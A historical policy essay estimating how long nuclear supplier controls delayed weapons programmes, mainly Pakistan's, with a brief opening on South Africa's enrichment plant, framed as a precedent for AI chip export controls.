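# How long nuclear supplier controls delayed weapons programmes, and what this implies for AI chip controls

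## Supplier controls and how a delay is measured

Supplier controls are restrictions that governments place on exports of equipment, materials and know-how that a buyer could use for a weapon or another capability they fear. Nuclear controls date from the 1940s, and the main exporters have coordinated them since the 1970s. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, controls cannot block a weapons programme completely, but they make it harder and more expensive. This can give other measures time to work, though the benefits are hard to measure.

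Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq and Libya all worked towards a bomb despite supplier controls, and their histories are the best evidence of how long these controls delayed weapons programmes. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese progress in AI, so the nuclear record now also serves as a precedent for chip controls.

### Why fissile material sets the pace

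Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing it is the most difficult step in building a weapon (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008). A state also has to design and assemble the device, but its engineers can do that while the production plant is still being built.

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Anything above 20% counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), though Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* puts the practical minimum for a warhead at 80%. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms from some of the uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel while the reactor operates. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

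The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Acton notes that some experts think a beginner could make one with less. The most useful milestone for comparing programmes is the first production of enough material for one bomb, partly because some states never tested a weapon and export restrictions mainly affect this step.

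Enrichment is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas very fast, and the difference in weight lets the operator draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. One machine achieves little, so engineers link centrifuges into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needs huge plants and a great deal of electricity. A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building and, by Wood and colleagues' comparison, draws about as much power per square metre as a food-service business.

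Both routes also have civil uses. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a low level, and a plant that makes this fuel can go on to make HEU. Sellers who wanted a nuclear export industry could not refuse all trade, so they had to decide what to sell, to whom and on what conditions.

### From secrecy to the trigger list

Between the McMahon Act of 1946 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States refused to transfer any nuclear technology, a strategy that Acton calls "develop and deny". It then began to sell reactors to buyers who accepted conditions such as inspection, but it still restricted enrichment technology, as Brazil found in 1954.

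Burr (2015), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the Brazilian episode from American records. Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent three chemists to West Germany, then still under Allied occupation, to learn about centrifuges from the scientist Wilhelm Groth. Brazil also dealt openly with a German firm, Sartorius-Werke, and asked the occupation authorities' Military Security Board to let the firm build and ship three low-capacity centrifuges. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who led the effort, assured the US High Commissioner that the purpose was peaceful. The State Department answered that the sale would breach occupation law, which tightly limited enrichment, and judged it "contrary to U.S. interests". The Board voted against the application on 9 November 1954. Brazil still got its centrifuges after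 West Germany regained sovereignty. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) dates the import to 1958.

Blocking a centrifuge sale was easy while the machines were poor and the Allies ran Germany, but neither was true by 1960. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had reproduced a much simpler and more reliable design at the University of Virginia, and German and Dutch scientists were developing centrifuges without secrecy. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, doubted that anyone could keep the technology under control but thought it "worth trying". During 1960 and 1961 the American, British, West German and Dutch governments reached an informal understanding to classify their centrifuge research. The understanding stayed informal, and in a letter to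 the White House the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) described the arrangements as voluntary and reported strong resistance to a formal agreement, particularly from the Germans.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made export restraint a legal duty. Article III.2 bars parties from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection. The clause does not list the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to decide what it covered. In 1974 the Zangger Committee published the first trigger list, so called because the sale of any item on it triggers the demand for safeguards.

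In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven supplier governments began talks in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included France, which was not part of the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's 1978 guidelines had their own trigger list. They went beyond Zangger's by covering technology as well as hardware and by asking members for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even under safeguards.

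Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences. The IAEA circulates the text at the members' request, as with the revision in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). The guidelines left a large gap because the trigger list names only items made specifically for nuclear work. It doesn't cover pressure transducers, for example, which Acton notes can monitor a centrifuge plant but do a similar job in other industries. The Group had no common list for such dual-use items until 1992, so for its first fourteen years it controlled complete plants much better than the parts that go into them.

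### Observed time and counterfactual time

A delay is the difference between two dates, and nobody can observe one of them:

$$\text{delay} = t_{\text{observed}} - t_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

The observed date is when a programme first had enough fissile material for a bomb. The counterfactual date is when the same programme, with the same managers, budget and politics, would have had enough if suppliers had sold freely. Managers and budget are held fixed because a badly run programme would have been slow in an open market too, and those years should not be attributed to the controls. If a programme closed before it had enough material, it has no observed date, and the closing date gives only a lower bound on the delay.

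Analysts cannot observe when a programme would have succeeded without controls, so they use a benchmark for that date and subtract it from the actual one. The resulting raw gap combines the effect of the controls, the effect of everything else that went wrong, and any error in the benchmark. Analysts can use three kinds of benchmark: engineering estimates made before the event, intelligence forecasts from the time, and the records of similar programmes that faced weaker controls.

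Engineering estimates could not be biased by knowledge of the outcome, but they tend to be too short. Levin and colleagues headed their 1964 table of results "minimum time required", and a minimum assumes steady funding, competent management and no change of mind among leaders. If delay is measured by subtracting that minimum from the time a programme actually took, time lost to ordinary problems within the programme is wrongly attributed to export controls.

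Intelligence analysts do take account of muddle, because they watch the actual programme. But that programme is already subject to controls, so they are usually forecasting when it will produce a weapon under those controls, not when it would have done so without them. They also see very little of it. In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification thought that China would lack gaseous diffusion technology for many years, but China had already begun building its diffusion plant at Lanzhou, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In April 1962, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reported strong signs that China meant to produce fissile material but no evidence that it was doing so. China tested a uranium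 bomb in October 1964.

Other officials overstated the danger. An AEC official estimated in 1960 that 20 to 30 more countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported Senator Albert Gore's claim that weapons-grade material was now within reach of "many nations". Half a century later, by Acton's count, fourteen states operated enrichment plants of any kind. That count does not show whether controls held the others back or whether most of them never wanted a plant.

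The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison with a similar programme under weaker controls, if one exists, but the possible comparisons vary widely. The National Security Archive, drawing on work by Wood's co-author R. Scott Kemp, describes an American team of no more than 15 people who learned to make centrifuges and ran a small cascade within 15 months. According to Wood and colleagues, Iran received its first blueprints and components from abroad in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines in April 2006. Export controls do not explain the whole difference of almost eighteen years, because the Americans also had Zippe's results, a national laboratory and no need to hide from inspectors.

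### The Union Carbide estimates

The most informative engineering estimates come from Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee for the AEC. In mid-February 1960 the AEC asked how quickly other countries could make enough HEU for a bomb with centrifuges. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960) followed eleven days after the first request.

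They sorted countries into three classes by technical competence and amount of industry, with class X high in both, class Z low in both and class Y in between. They estimated that the United States would need four years to build a plant yielding 50 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for at least one weapon, and to produce the first bomb. To adjust this estimate for other countries, they used an index of industrial capability, √(S × L), where S compares a country's total consumption of steel and electricity with America's and L compares consumption per head. Fitting the index to past industrial projects gave about 5 years for class X, 6.5 for class Y and 8 for class Z. All but roughly a year of each figure is construction time.

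These numbers are rough. In its covering letter, the company disclaimed any special qualification for translating American requirements into foreign ones, and as far as the engineers knew, nobody had yet successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. The study also assumed that a country without a centrifuge could buy a prototype. Class X and Y countries would copy it, while Class Z countries would buy finished machines and hire foreign advisers. This assumption matters more for measuring delay than the roughness of the numbers, because it makes the 1960 figures estimates of the counterfactual time a country would need with hardly any supplier controls.

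By 1964 Union Carbide had done three years of experiments, and Levin, Powers and Von Halle repeated the exercise, this time estimating how long a country would need if it knew nothing of the American work. Censors removed the table of estimates from the copy the government later released, but the estimates appear in a summary the AEC sent to the White House in November 1965.

| Class | Examples in the 1965 summary | 1960 estimate, prototype for sale | 1964 estimate, with US know-how | 1964 estimate, without it | Years that know-how saves |
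|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Y | Brazil, Israel, India | 6.5 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Z | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 | 9 | probably never | no finite number |

The National Security Archive's overview of these documents gives about 9 years for a class Y country without American know-how, which would mean that the know-how saves a middling country only 2 years. This looks like a mistake, because the AEC's summary gives 12 years. An uncensored passage in the full study also supports the higher figure. Levin and colleagues add 2 to 3 years for an X country that has to develop the centrifuge on its own and 4 to 5 years for a Y country. Since a Y country would need 7 years with American know-how, a total of 12 fits that range and a total of 9 is too low.

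The corrected figures show that know-how matters more to a country with weaker industry, not less, as the mistaken figure implied. Know-how shortens the estimate by three years for West Germany and five for Brazil, while Pakistan would take nine years with it and probably never succeed without it. This is what one would expect if an industrial state can reinvent what it cannot obtain. The rise from 5 to 8 years for class X also doesn't reflect growing pessimism about centrifuges, because the two studies agree when their assumptions match. For every class, the 1960 estimate with a prototype for sale is within a year of the 1964 estimate with know-how.

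Even with the American details, any country would have needed several years. For the centrifuge model behind these totals, Levin and colleagues estimated that building the small plant would take 2.6 years in class X, 3.6 in class Y and 4.8 in class Z. The remaining two to four years of each total were mainly for learning to make the machines and run them as a cascade, and then accumulating enough enriched uranium for a weapon.

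The three and five years are the delay from keeping design information secret while everything else stays on sale, not the effect of export controls in general. The engineers assumed that a class Y country would import some of its hardware and a class Z country nearly all of it. A working embargo on components would add to the delay, but they did not try to estimate by how much. Consumption of steel and electricity is a crude proxy for the ability to run a difficult project, so the differences between classes are more reliable than the figure for any single country.

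### Other brakes and other routes

Cost also slows programmes. In 1960 Levin and colleagues estimated that a plant of the older centrifuge design would cost a class Z country about $62 million, a sum such a country would have to be highly motivated to spend. Technology can also fail without an embargo. The wartime Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because the trial machines kept breaking down, and an American laser-enrichment programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion, according to Acton. Poor management can waste years without any single event that marks the delay.

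Political decisions and attacks also delay programmes. Governments hesitate or bargain. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 and resumed it in January 2006, so diplomacy interrupted the work for a little over two years. War can end a programme, and sabotage can set one back, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Some of these causes are hard to separate from the controls. A programme that cannot buy good parts has more breakdowns and costs more, and its political backers may lose patience. In such a case, we can't say exactly how many of the lost years were due to the controls, so the estimate has to be a range.

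Another difficulty is that a state needs only one route to succeed. The date of its first bomb depends on the fastest route open to it, so slowing one route delays the bomb only until another becomes faster. The 1964 figures for a class Y country were 12 years by centrifuge without American know-how and 7 with it. If a reactor and a reprocessing plant would take 9 years either way (an invented number), secrecy would delay the centrifuge route by five years but the bomb by only two. Levin and colleagues expected something like this substitution. They thought a class Y country that wanted a few weapons in secret would find plutonium the surer choice, because the open literature already contained the necessary information.

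In the Brazilian case, the two measures of delay give very different results. The 1954 veto delayed the arrival of three centrifuges by somewhat less than four years, since the firm still had to build the machines when the Board turned the application down. But it had almost no effect on when Brazil could have built a bomb. The machines had so little capacity, Burr writes, that they would have needed many years to make enough HEU for one weapon. In 1960 a State Department expert called them "slightly obsolete" and saw no particular cause for concern in Brazil's having them.

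## Pakistan: a uranium programme built from uncontrolled parts

Union Carbide's engineers thought Pakistan would probably never make centrifuges work without outside know-how. Pakistan got that know-how by theft, and it bought many of the parts from Western firms that could often sell them legally. By the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Supplier controls did stop the plutonium plant that Pakistan had wanted first, but the controls on centrifuge technology mostly failed.

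### The French contract and its end

After Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided in 1972 to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American records. The plant was the right size for the used fuel from Pakistan's only power reactor, a Canadian-supplied reactor at Karachi. The IAEA inspected that reactor, so to get plutonium for a bomb, Pakistan would have had to divert fuel secretly or break its agreements openly.

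After India's 1974 nuclear test, suppliers began to withdraw from nuclear cooperation with Pakistan. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig 2014), a thesis based on British and American archives, describes how Canada quarrelled with Pakistan over safeguards and ended all nuclear cooperation in December 1976. When Britain received enquiries about fuel for Pakistan's Canadian reactor, officials decided that the state-owned fuel company, British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), should not respond.

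France took longer. The Carter administration cut off development aid to Pakistan over the plant in September 1977, without announcing it. The French government then proposed changing the design so the plant would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unusable in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb. They backed out, and Zia announced the cancellation on 23 August 1978.

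The French left behind blueprints and a partly built plant at Chashma. Pakistan meant to finish it alone and made enquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid, but the site remained an "empty shell" for decades, according to an account cited in a second National Security Archive collection (2011). The French refusal had a more visible result than any other measure against Pakistan, partly because Pakistan needed a complete plant of a kind already on the trigger list and depended on one seller.

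### Khan's designs and the plant at Kahuta

Pakistan had not waited for France's decision. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and he stole plans for its centrifuges. The Dutch authorities suspected him of spying in 1975 but did not stop him, which some later studies describe as missing the best chance to halt the programme. Khan returned to Pakistan around the end of that year and built a network to buy what the plans required. The same network later sold the technology to other states.

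The plans lacked a Dutch remedy for the vibrations that can make a centrifuge crash, so Khan's engineers had to find their own.

American analysts had not expected this. In August 1974 they judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could start a secret centrifuge programme without their getting some sign of it, and for the next four years their forecasts for Pakistan dealt almost entirely with plutonium. As late as April 1978, the CIA concluded in a study that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. Craig notes that, judging by its declassified parts, the study did not consider centrifuges. Britain had already told Washington that Pakistan seemed to be buying parts for them.

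By December 1978 an Australian diplomat had seen hectic construction at Kahuta, east of Rawalpindi. On 24 January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted Zia with satellite photographs of the enrichment plant there. Zia called the charge absurd and offered to let American experts inspect any site they liked, but his foreign ministry then refused the visit.

Kahuta's first production of enough HEU for a bomb could have been any time from 1983 to 1986. The National Security Archive, following David Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, gives 1983 and says that in the next two years Pakistan "cold tested" a device, checking that its components worked without a nuclear explosion. But a CIA warning memorandum of August 1984, published in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, gave a best technical estimate that weapon-sized quantities were at least two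 years away. American officials had no doubt by June 1986, when Kenneth Adelman, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), wrote that Pakistan had overcome an important "hurdle" and was enriching uranium to a level sufficient for one or more devices, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The 1983 date deserves somewhat more weight because it comes from later research.

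Pakistan did not explode a device until 28 May 1998, when it set off five, two weeks after India had tested its own.

### How the trigger list missed the inverters

A centrifuge motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains supply, and the frequency sets the motor's speed. An inverter provides this current. Other industries also use inverters to run high-speed motors, so the trigger list did not include them.

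Craig has reconstructed from British files how one order got through. Late in 1976 a West German consultancy called TEAM Industries, acting for the government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, asked for inverters from Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, the British operation of an American company. E. S. Harris, managing director of the Swindon firm, suspected that the customer wanted them for centrifuges. He told BNFL, which had bought similar inverters from him for its own enrichment work, and at the beginning of December BNFL asked the Department of Energy whether the sale raised any proliferation problem.

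BNFL's engineers examined the specifications and concluded that the inverters were meant for centrifuges. Michael James, the energy official in charge, thought the purpose was most likely military, while Denis Fakley at the Ministry of Defence thought it might be innocent. Their disagreement made little practical difference, because British export law did not cover inverters. James expected a revision to fix that in two or three months, but the ban on exporting them came into force almost two years later.

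The consultancy's role created a second gap, because it was unclear which country's export law applied. Britain asked West Germany to intervene, since a German firm was supplying the Pakistanis, but the British diplomat handling the matter in Bonn was put off for months. In September 1977 the German export office agreed that the inverters were for an enrichment plant, but said German law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them. Within a week, Foreign Office lawyers concluded that Emerson was only supplying TEAM and that the export to Pakistan was Germany's responsibility.

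Stopping the sale without clear legal authority also risked a claim for compensation. The order was worth £400,000, and Harris had told officials that it would save jobs. By the time the Department of Energy decided to stop the export, at the end of September 1977, Emerson had already shipped the first batch.

In March 1978 Harris reported a second enquiry, made through a different agent, for £2 million worth of inverters. The buyers said the inverters were for a textile mill. Christopher Burdess, who followed nuclear matters at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the mill and pointed out that it had no means of spinning cloth. The British government then consulted Washington, where Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, questioned how reliable the intelligence was. The matter became public through parliamentary questions from Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, in July and newspaper stories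 in October. By then ministers had decided on a ban, which came into force on 9 November 1978.

The British stopped one sale that went through an intermediary, but they could not recover the inverters Emerson had already shipped. Pakistan's engineers soon learned to make their own copies. An Emerson manager had told the *Guardian* that October that the customer could easily buy elsewhere, and that there was "nothing magic" about an inverter. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but officials in London had made the same point in December 1976.

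### Three hundred protests

Without a common rule on dual-use items, Britain and the United States had to persuade other governments one sale at a time, using démarches, which are formal diplomatic messages asking a government to act. Britain sent its first démarches about inverters on 26 October 1978. On 4 November the State Department sent one to twelve members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, mainly about the unfinished reprocessing plant. By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300, or roughly nine a month.

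Richard Williamson, an ACDA official, reviewed the campaign that month in a report that closes the National Security Archive's collection. He wrote that the campaign aimed to exploit Pakistan's shortage of scientists, managers and above all engineers, keep it from using more advanced countries' industry, and delay it by forcing it to make parts itself. He thought the effort had been "relatively successful", especially against enrichment and less so against reprocessing. The stopped items he listed included centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and centrifuge bellows from France.

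This is hard to convert into years of delay. Williamson was assessing work his own agency had helped carry out, and he counted blocked sales, which delay a programme only if the buyer cannot get the item elsewhere or make it. His example of the French bellows shows the problem, since 1,000 of them had got through. American intelligence had been more pessimistic at the start of the campaign. In January 1979 John Despres, the national intelligence officer for proliferation, wrote that Pakistan had probably acquired all the technology critical to running the plant, and that export controls could "marginally complicate" its programme.

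West Germany was the weakest point in the controls. When the American message arrived in November 1978, the diplomat Hans-Werner Schlautenberger doubted that Pakistan had such intentions. He worried about headlines announcing a German-American nuclear boycott and said that his country's export controls were more than adequate. Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment in West Germany by then. According to Craig, the German government also assured Britain that its controls covered inverters. Yet Williamson recorded that it had taken a series of démarches to persuade West Germany to halt exports of inverters, zirconium tubes and tritium targets. West Germany's reluctance was partly commercial. Sweden struggled instead with how to control exports that were on no agreed list.

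The campaign also taught Pakistan ways around the controls. Burdess had warned in April 1978 that blocking the inverter order might only push the Pakistanis into more secretive methods, and in later years their agents did buy in small lots, through intermediaries and in countries not previously involved. Forcing a country to make its own parts delays it only once, and after that the control on those parts has lost most of its value. When General Vernon Walters, an envoy of President Reagan, confronted Zia in October 1982 with a list of suspicious purchases, Zia answered that Pakistan could make everything on it at home. This is weak evidence, because he was denying that the purchases had happened. Pakistan's agents were still trying to buy inverters in 1981 and 1982, and ACDA was still pressing Turkey about its inverter exports in 1984, so Pakistan was not self-sufficient. Its home-made inverters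 were presumably too few or not good enough.

### How long the controls delayed the bomb

American forecasts from the period give one set of dates against which to compare the outcome.

| Date of forecast | What analysts expected | What the forecast assumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | No weapon before 1980 | Extensive foreign assistance |
| December 1975 | A plutonium device as early as 1978 | Access to a reprocessing plant |
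| April 1978 | A crude device probably many years away | Plutonium route only |
| January 1979 | An HEU test by 1983, more likely 1984 | Main centrifuge parts already bought or soon to be |
| June 1981 | Not enough fissile material for a test until 1983 | Production at Kahuta |
| August 1984 | Weapon-sized quantities at least two years away | Production at Kahuta |

The January 1979 forecast is the most useful for judging the campaign against parts, because the analysts who made it expected that campaign to achieve little. If Pakistan had enough HEU in 1983, it was on time or slightly early, and 300 démarches had no visible effect on the date. If it didn't have enough until 1986, it was two or three years late, partly because of the missing parts and partly because of ordinary trouble with difficult machines. So the restrictions on parts delayed the uranium route by between zero and three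 years, probably by about one.

Another comparison supports a low figure. A little over seven years passed between Khan's return at the end of 1975 and 1983. Union Carbide estimated eight or nine years for countries in Pakistan's class with know-how and imported hardware. Either the restrictions delayed Pakistan very little, or by the 1970s it was more capable than its class suggested and would have been even faster in an open market. Because of the second possibility, the estimated delay from restricting parts should not be zero.

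But supplier controls also include the secrecy of the centrifuge designs and the denial of the French plant, so the comparison should be with a programme that could have bought everything from 1972. Three rough benchmarks for that programme give similar dates. Adding the engineers' eight or nine years to 1972 gives 1980 or 1981. In August 1974, analysts gave 1980 as the earliest date if Pakistan had a great deal of foreign help. For plutonium, the 1978 date in the second row was the earliest technically feasible, and it looks unrealistic because the plant at Chashma was still unfinished when the French left. But in January 1979 analysts still thought Pakistan might have enough plutonium for one device by 1982 even without France, and it could hardly have taken longer with French help.

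That puts the counterfactual date between 1980 and 1982 and the observed date between 1983 and 1986:

$$1983 - 1982 = 1 \text{ year}, \qquad 1986 - 1980 = 6 \text{ years}$$

The estimated delay for Pakistan is therefore one to six years, with a best guess of two or three. The best guess is in the lower half of the range because the 1983 date has better support and because all three benchmarks are close to minimum times, which makes the delay look longer than it was. Confidence is moderate in the range, perhaps 70%, and low in the best guess. If the estimate is about right, most of the delay came from the years up to 1975, when Pakistan was relying on a plutonium plant it never received and did not yet have centrifuge designs. The late campaign against inverters and similar parts contributed less.

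The plutonium route took much longer. Pakistan's first reactor for making plutonium outside international inspection, at Khushab, started up only in 1998 and would have needed another year or two to produce enough for a bomb. That is close to two decades after the expected date of 1980 to 1982.

Not all of that gap can be counted as delay caused by the controls, though. Once Kahuta was producing HEU, Pakistan already had one kind of fissile material and much less reason to hurry with a plutonium reactor. The controls plausibly account for the years until the mid-1980s and an unknown part of the years after that. A fair range for the delay they caused is five to twenty years, with low confidence.

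It is also unclear whether reprocessing was what held Pakistan up. American officials feared that a smaller facility at a Pakistani research institute could separate enough plutonium for several bombs, and in 1978 the CIA thought Pakistan could put together a crude reprocessing plant in about five years. Williamson considered reprocessing the less successful half of his campaign. Pakistan lacked used fuel outside safeguards. The IAEA reported in 1981 that Pakistan might have diverted plutonium from the Karachi reactor, which was under safeguards, but inspections made any large diversion risky. Safeguards and Canada's withdrawal may have done as much to close the plutonium route as the cancellation at Chashma.

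So the common reading is roughly right that the controls delayed the uranium bomb by little, but it overstates the plutonium delay, which it puts at about twenty years. It also leaves out how the two routes affected each other. Pakistani agents were ordering inverters at least twenty months before Zia announced the end of the French contract, so the cancellation did not cause Pakistan to turn to centrifuges, but it did leave Pakistan dependent on them. Western governments had spent those twenty months mostly watching the plutonium route. British officials had argued in the spring of 1977 that centrifuges were the greater danger, though Britain had a reason to play down the risks of reprocessing because it was planning a large reprocessing plant of its own. The Carter administration kept its attention on plutonium.

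### What the United States did with the time

In March 1979 Ambassador Hummel told Washington that supplier controls without sanctions would only "buy time". Pakistan wanted the bomb because it feared India, and he thought the time would be wasted unless someone addressed that fear. He saw multilateral security guarantees as the only workable way to do so. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid for the same purpose. Their superiors rejected it, partly because Congress would never have agreed to pay off a country so evidently building a bomb. That month an interagency group looked at every combination of incentives and penalties and rated the prospects of all of them as poor.

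In October 1978, after the French contract had fallen through, the United States told Pakistan that it was ready to resume aid, on the assumption that Pakistan had no intention of developing a nuclear capability. Evidence of the centrifuge programme was accumulating at the time. On 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid again, this time under the Symington amendment, which bars aid to countries that import enrichment technology without adequate safeguards.

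Other governments did not follow. When Carter's special envoy, Gerard Smith, toured Western Europe that November, the French said they had done enough by cancelling the plant, the West Germans would not commit themselves, the Dutch wanted time to think, and the British said the solution lay with India. Britain was then selling India Jaguar strike aircraft, which increased the insecurity that drove the Pakistani programme.

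By June 1979 the State Department had concluded that its efforts had "reached a dead end". It no longer expected to reverse the enrichment programme and aimed instead to keep Pakistan from testing a weapon, as the Wilson Center's documents record. The goal therefore changed six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the event usually blamed for the change. The invasion made Washington less willing to punish Pakistan, because the Afghan resistance depended on supplies that came through the country. In January 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for now. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, but Zia dismissed the sum as "peanuts".

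The Reagan administration offered much more, a package worth billions of dollars that included F-16 fighter-bombers. Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. Efforts to block exports continued alongside the aid. In December 1982 Reagan told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test nuclear devices, pass on the technology to make them, breach safeguards, or reprocess spent fuel outside safeguards.

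That list did not include enrichment, the part of the programme that was going best. Reagan added it in a letter of September 1984, which asked Zia to keep enrichment at or below 5%, enough for reactor fuel but not for a weapon. Adelman had wanted the letter to threaten an end to aid, but it warned only that exceeding 5% would have the same implications for the relationship as breaking the other limits. Zia's written reply did not mention the 5% limit. Less than two years later Adelman reported that Pakistan had exceeded it, and complained that Zia had learned he could "lie to us with impunity".

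In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others in Congress wanted aid to depend on certification that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House got a weaker version, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that aid reduced the risk of its acquiring one. Reagan certified this in 1986 and again in 1987, after American customs officers had arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta. Congress let the Symington waiver lapse that year, then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had asked for.

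The United States' only gain may have been that Pakistan delayed testing. Pakistan could probably have tested in the mid-1980s but waited until 1998, and for part of that time it would have lost a great deal of American aid if it had tested. It is unclear how much the threat of losing aid mattered, since India did not test in those years either, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, had told the Americans in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not in using it.

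Soviet forces left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to make the annual certification, and most American aid stopped. Pakistan had acquired enough HEU for a bomb between four and seven years earlier.

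## South Africa: an enrichment plant built at home

South African scientists developed their own enrichment process in the 1960s, without stolen centrifuge plans to work from. They built a pilot plant outside Pretoria to use the process, and by August 1979 they had enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Foreign suppliers refused to provide some parts, and from the mid-1970s the United States withheld reactor fuel. Having to invent a process probably delayed South Africa by a year or more, and the missing parts delayed it by less. The fuel cut-off came too late to delay the first bomb.

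### The Y-Plant

South Africa mines uranium, and the government said publicly that it took up enrichment to raise the price of its uranium exports, which was a credible reason. The work began secretly in a small warehouse in central Pretoria, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group whose history of the programme draws on interviews with South African officials. By the end of 1967 the Atomic Energy Board, the state nuclear agency, had enriched uranium on a laboratory scale. Early in 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant.

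The Board had also been designing a reactor to make plutonium, and in 1967 it started up a small test version that depended on American enriched uranium and heavy water. It dropped the design in 1969 because the reactor could not compete with ordinary power reactors and was taking resources from enrichment. South Africa made this decision on its own, before suppliers turned against the country.

The most precise dates for the plant come from Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, the Board's successor, and chaired the committee that later oversaw the dismantling of the weapons. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the enrichment project to Parliament in July 1970, stressing its peaceful purpose. Construction of the pilot plant, known as the Y-Plant, began in 1971. The first stages started up at the end of 1974, and the whole cascade was running by March 1977. The plant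 took months to reach full enrichment, so operators did not withdraw the first HEU until January 1978.

Work on the explosive progressed faster than uranium enrichment. The minister of mines approved research into nuclear explosives for civil engineering in 1971, and in 1974 Vorster approved the development of one, along with an underground test site. By mid-1977 the Board had a device without an HEU core, and two shafts in the Kalahari Desert were ready for a test with a dummy core. Soviet intelligence detected the site, Western governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the site that August.

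The Y-Plant broke down in August 1979 and produced no more HEU until July 1981. In November 1979, engineers loaded a second device with about 55 kilograms of uranium enriched to roughly 80%. All of that uranium must have left the plant before the breakdown, so South Africa had enough for a bomb of its own design by August 1979 at the latest. The IAEA's threshold is lower, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 31 kilograms of HEU at 80% enrichment. South Africa would have reached that threshold around the end of 1978 if output was steady.

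These dates depend on South African records, which the IAEA has checked. Its inspectors reported in 1992 that the operating records they first received were not enough. They spent 21 months comparing the plant's records with its declared output, and the agency accepted South Africa's account in September 1993.

### Spinning the gas instead of the machine

The South African process, called Helikon, is a form of aerodynamic enrichment. It relies on the same effect as a gas centrifuge, but only the gas spins. Operators mix uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, with much more hydrogen and blow the mixture at high speed into a small fixed tube. The gas spirals towards the ends of the tube, and the heavier uranium-238 tends to collect near the wall. One outlet draws off the gas near the wall, which is slightly poorer in uranium-235, and another draws off the slightly richer gas.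 The plant repeats this step through many stages, as a centrifuge cascade does.

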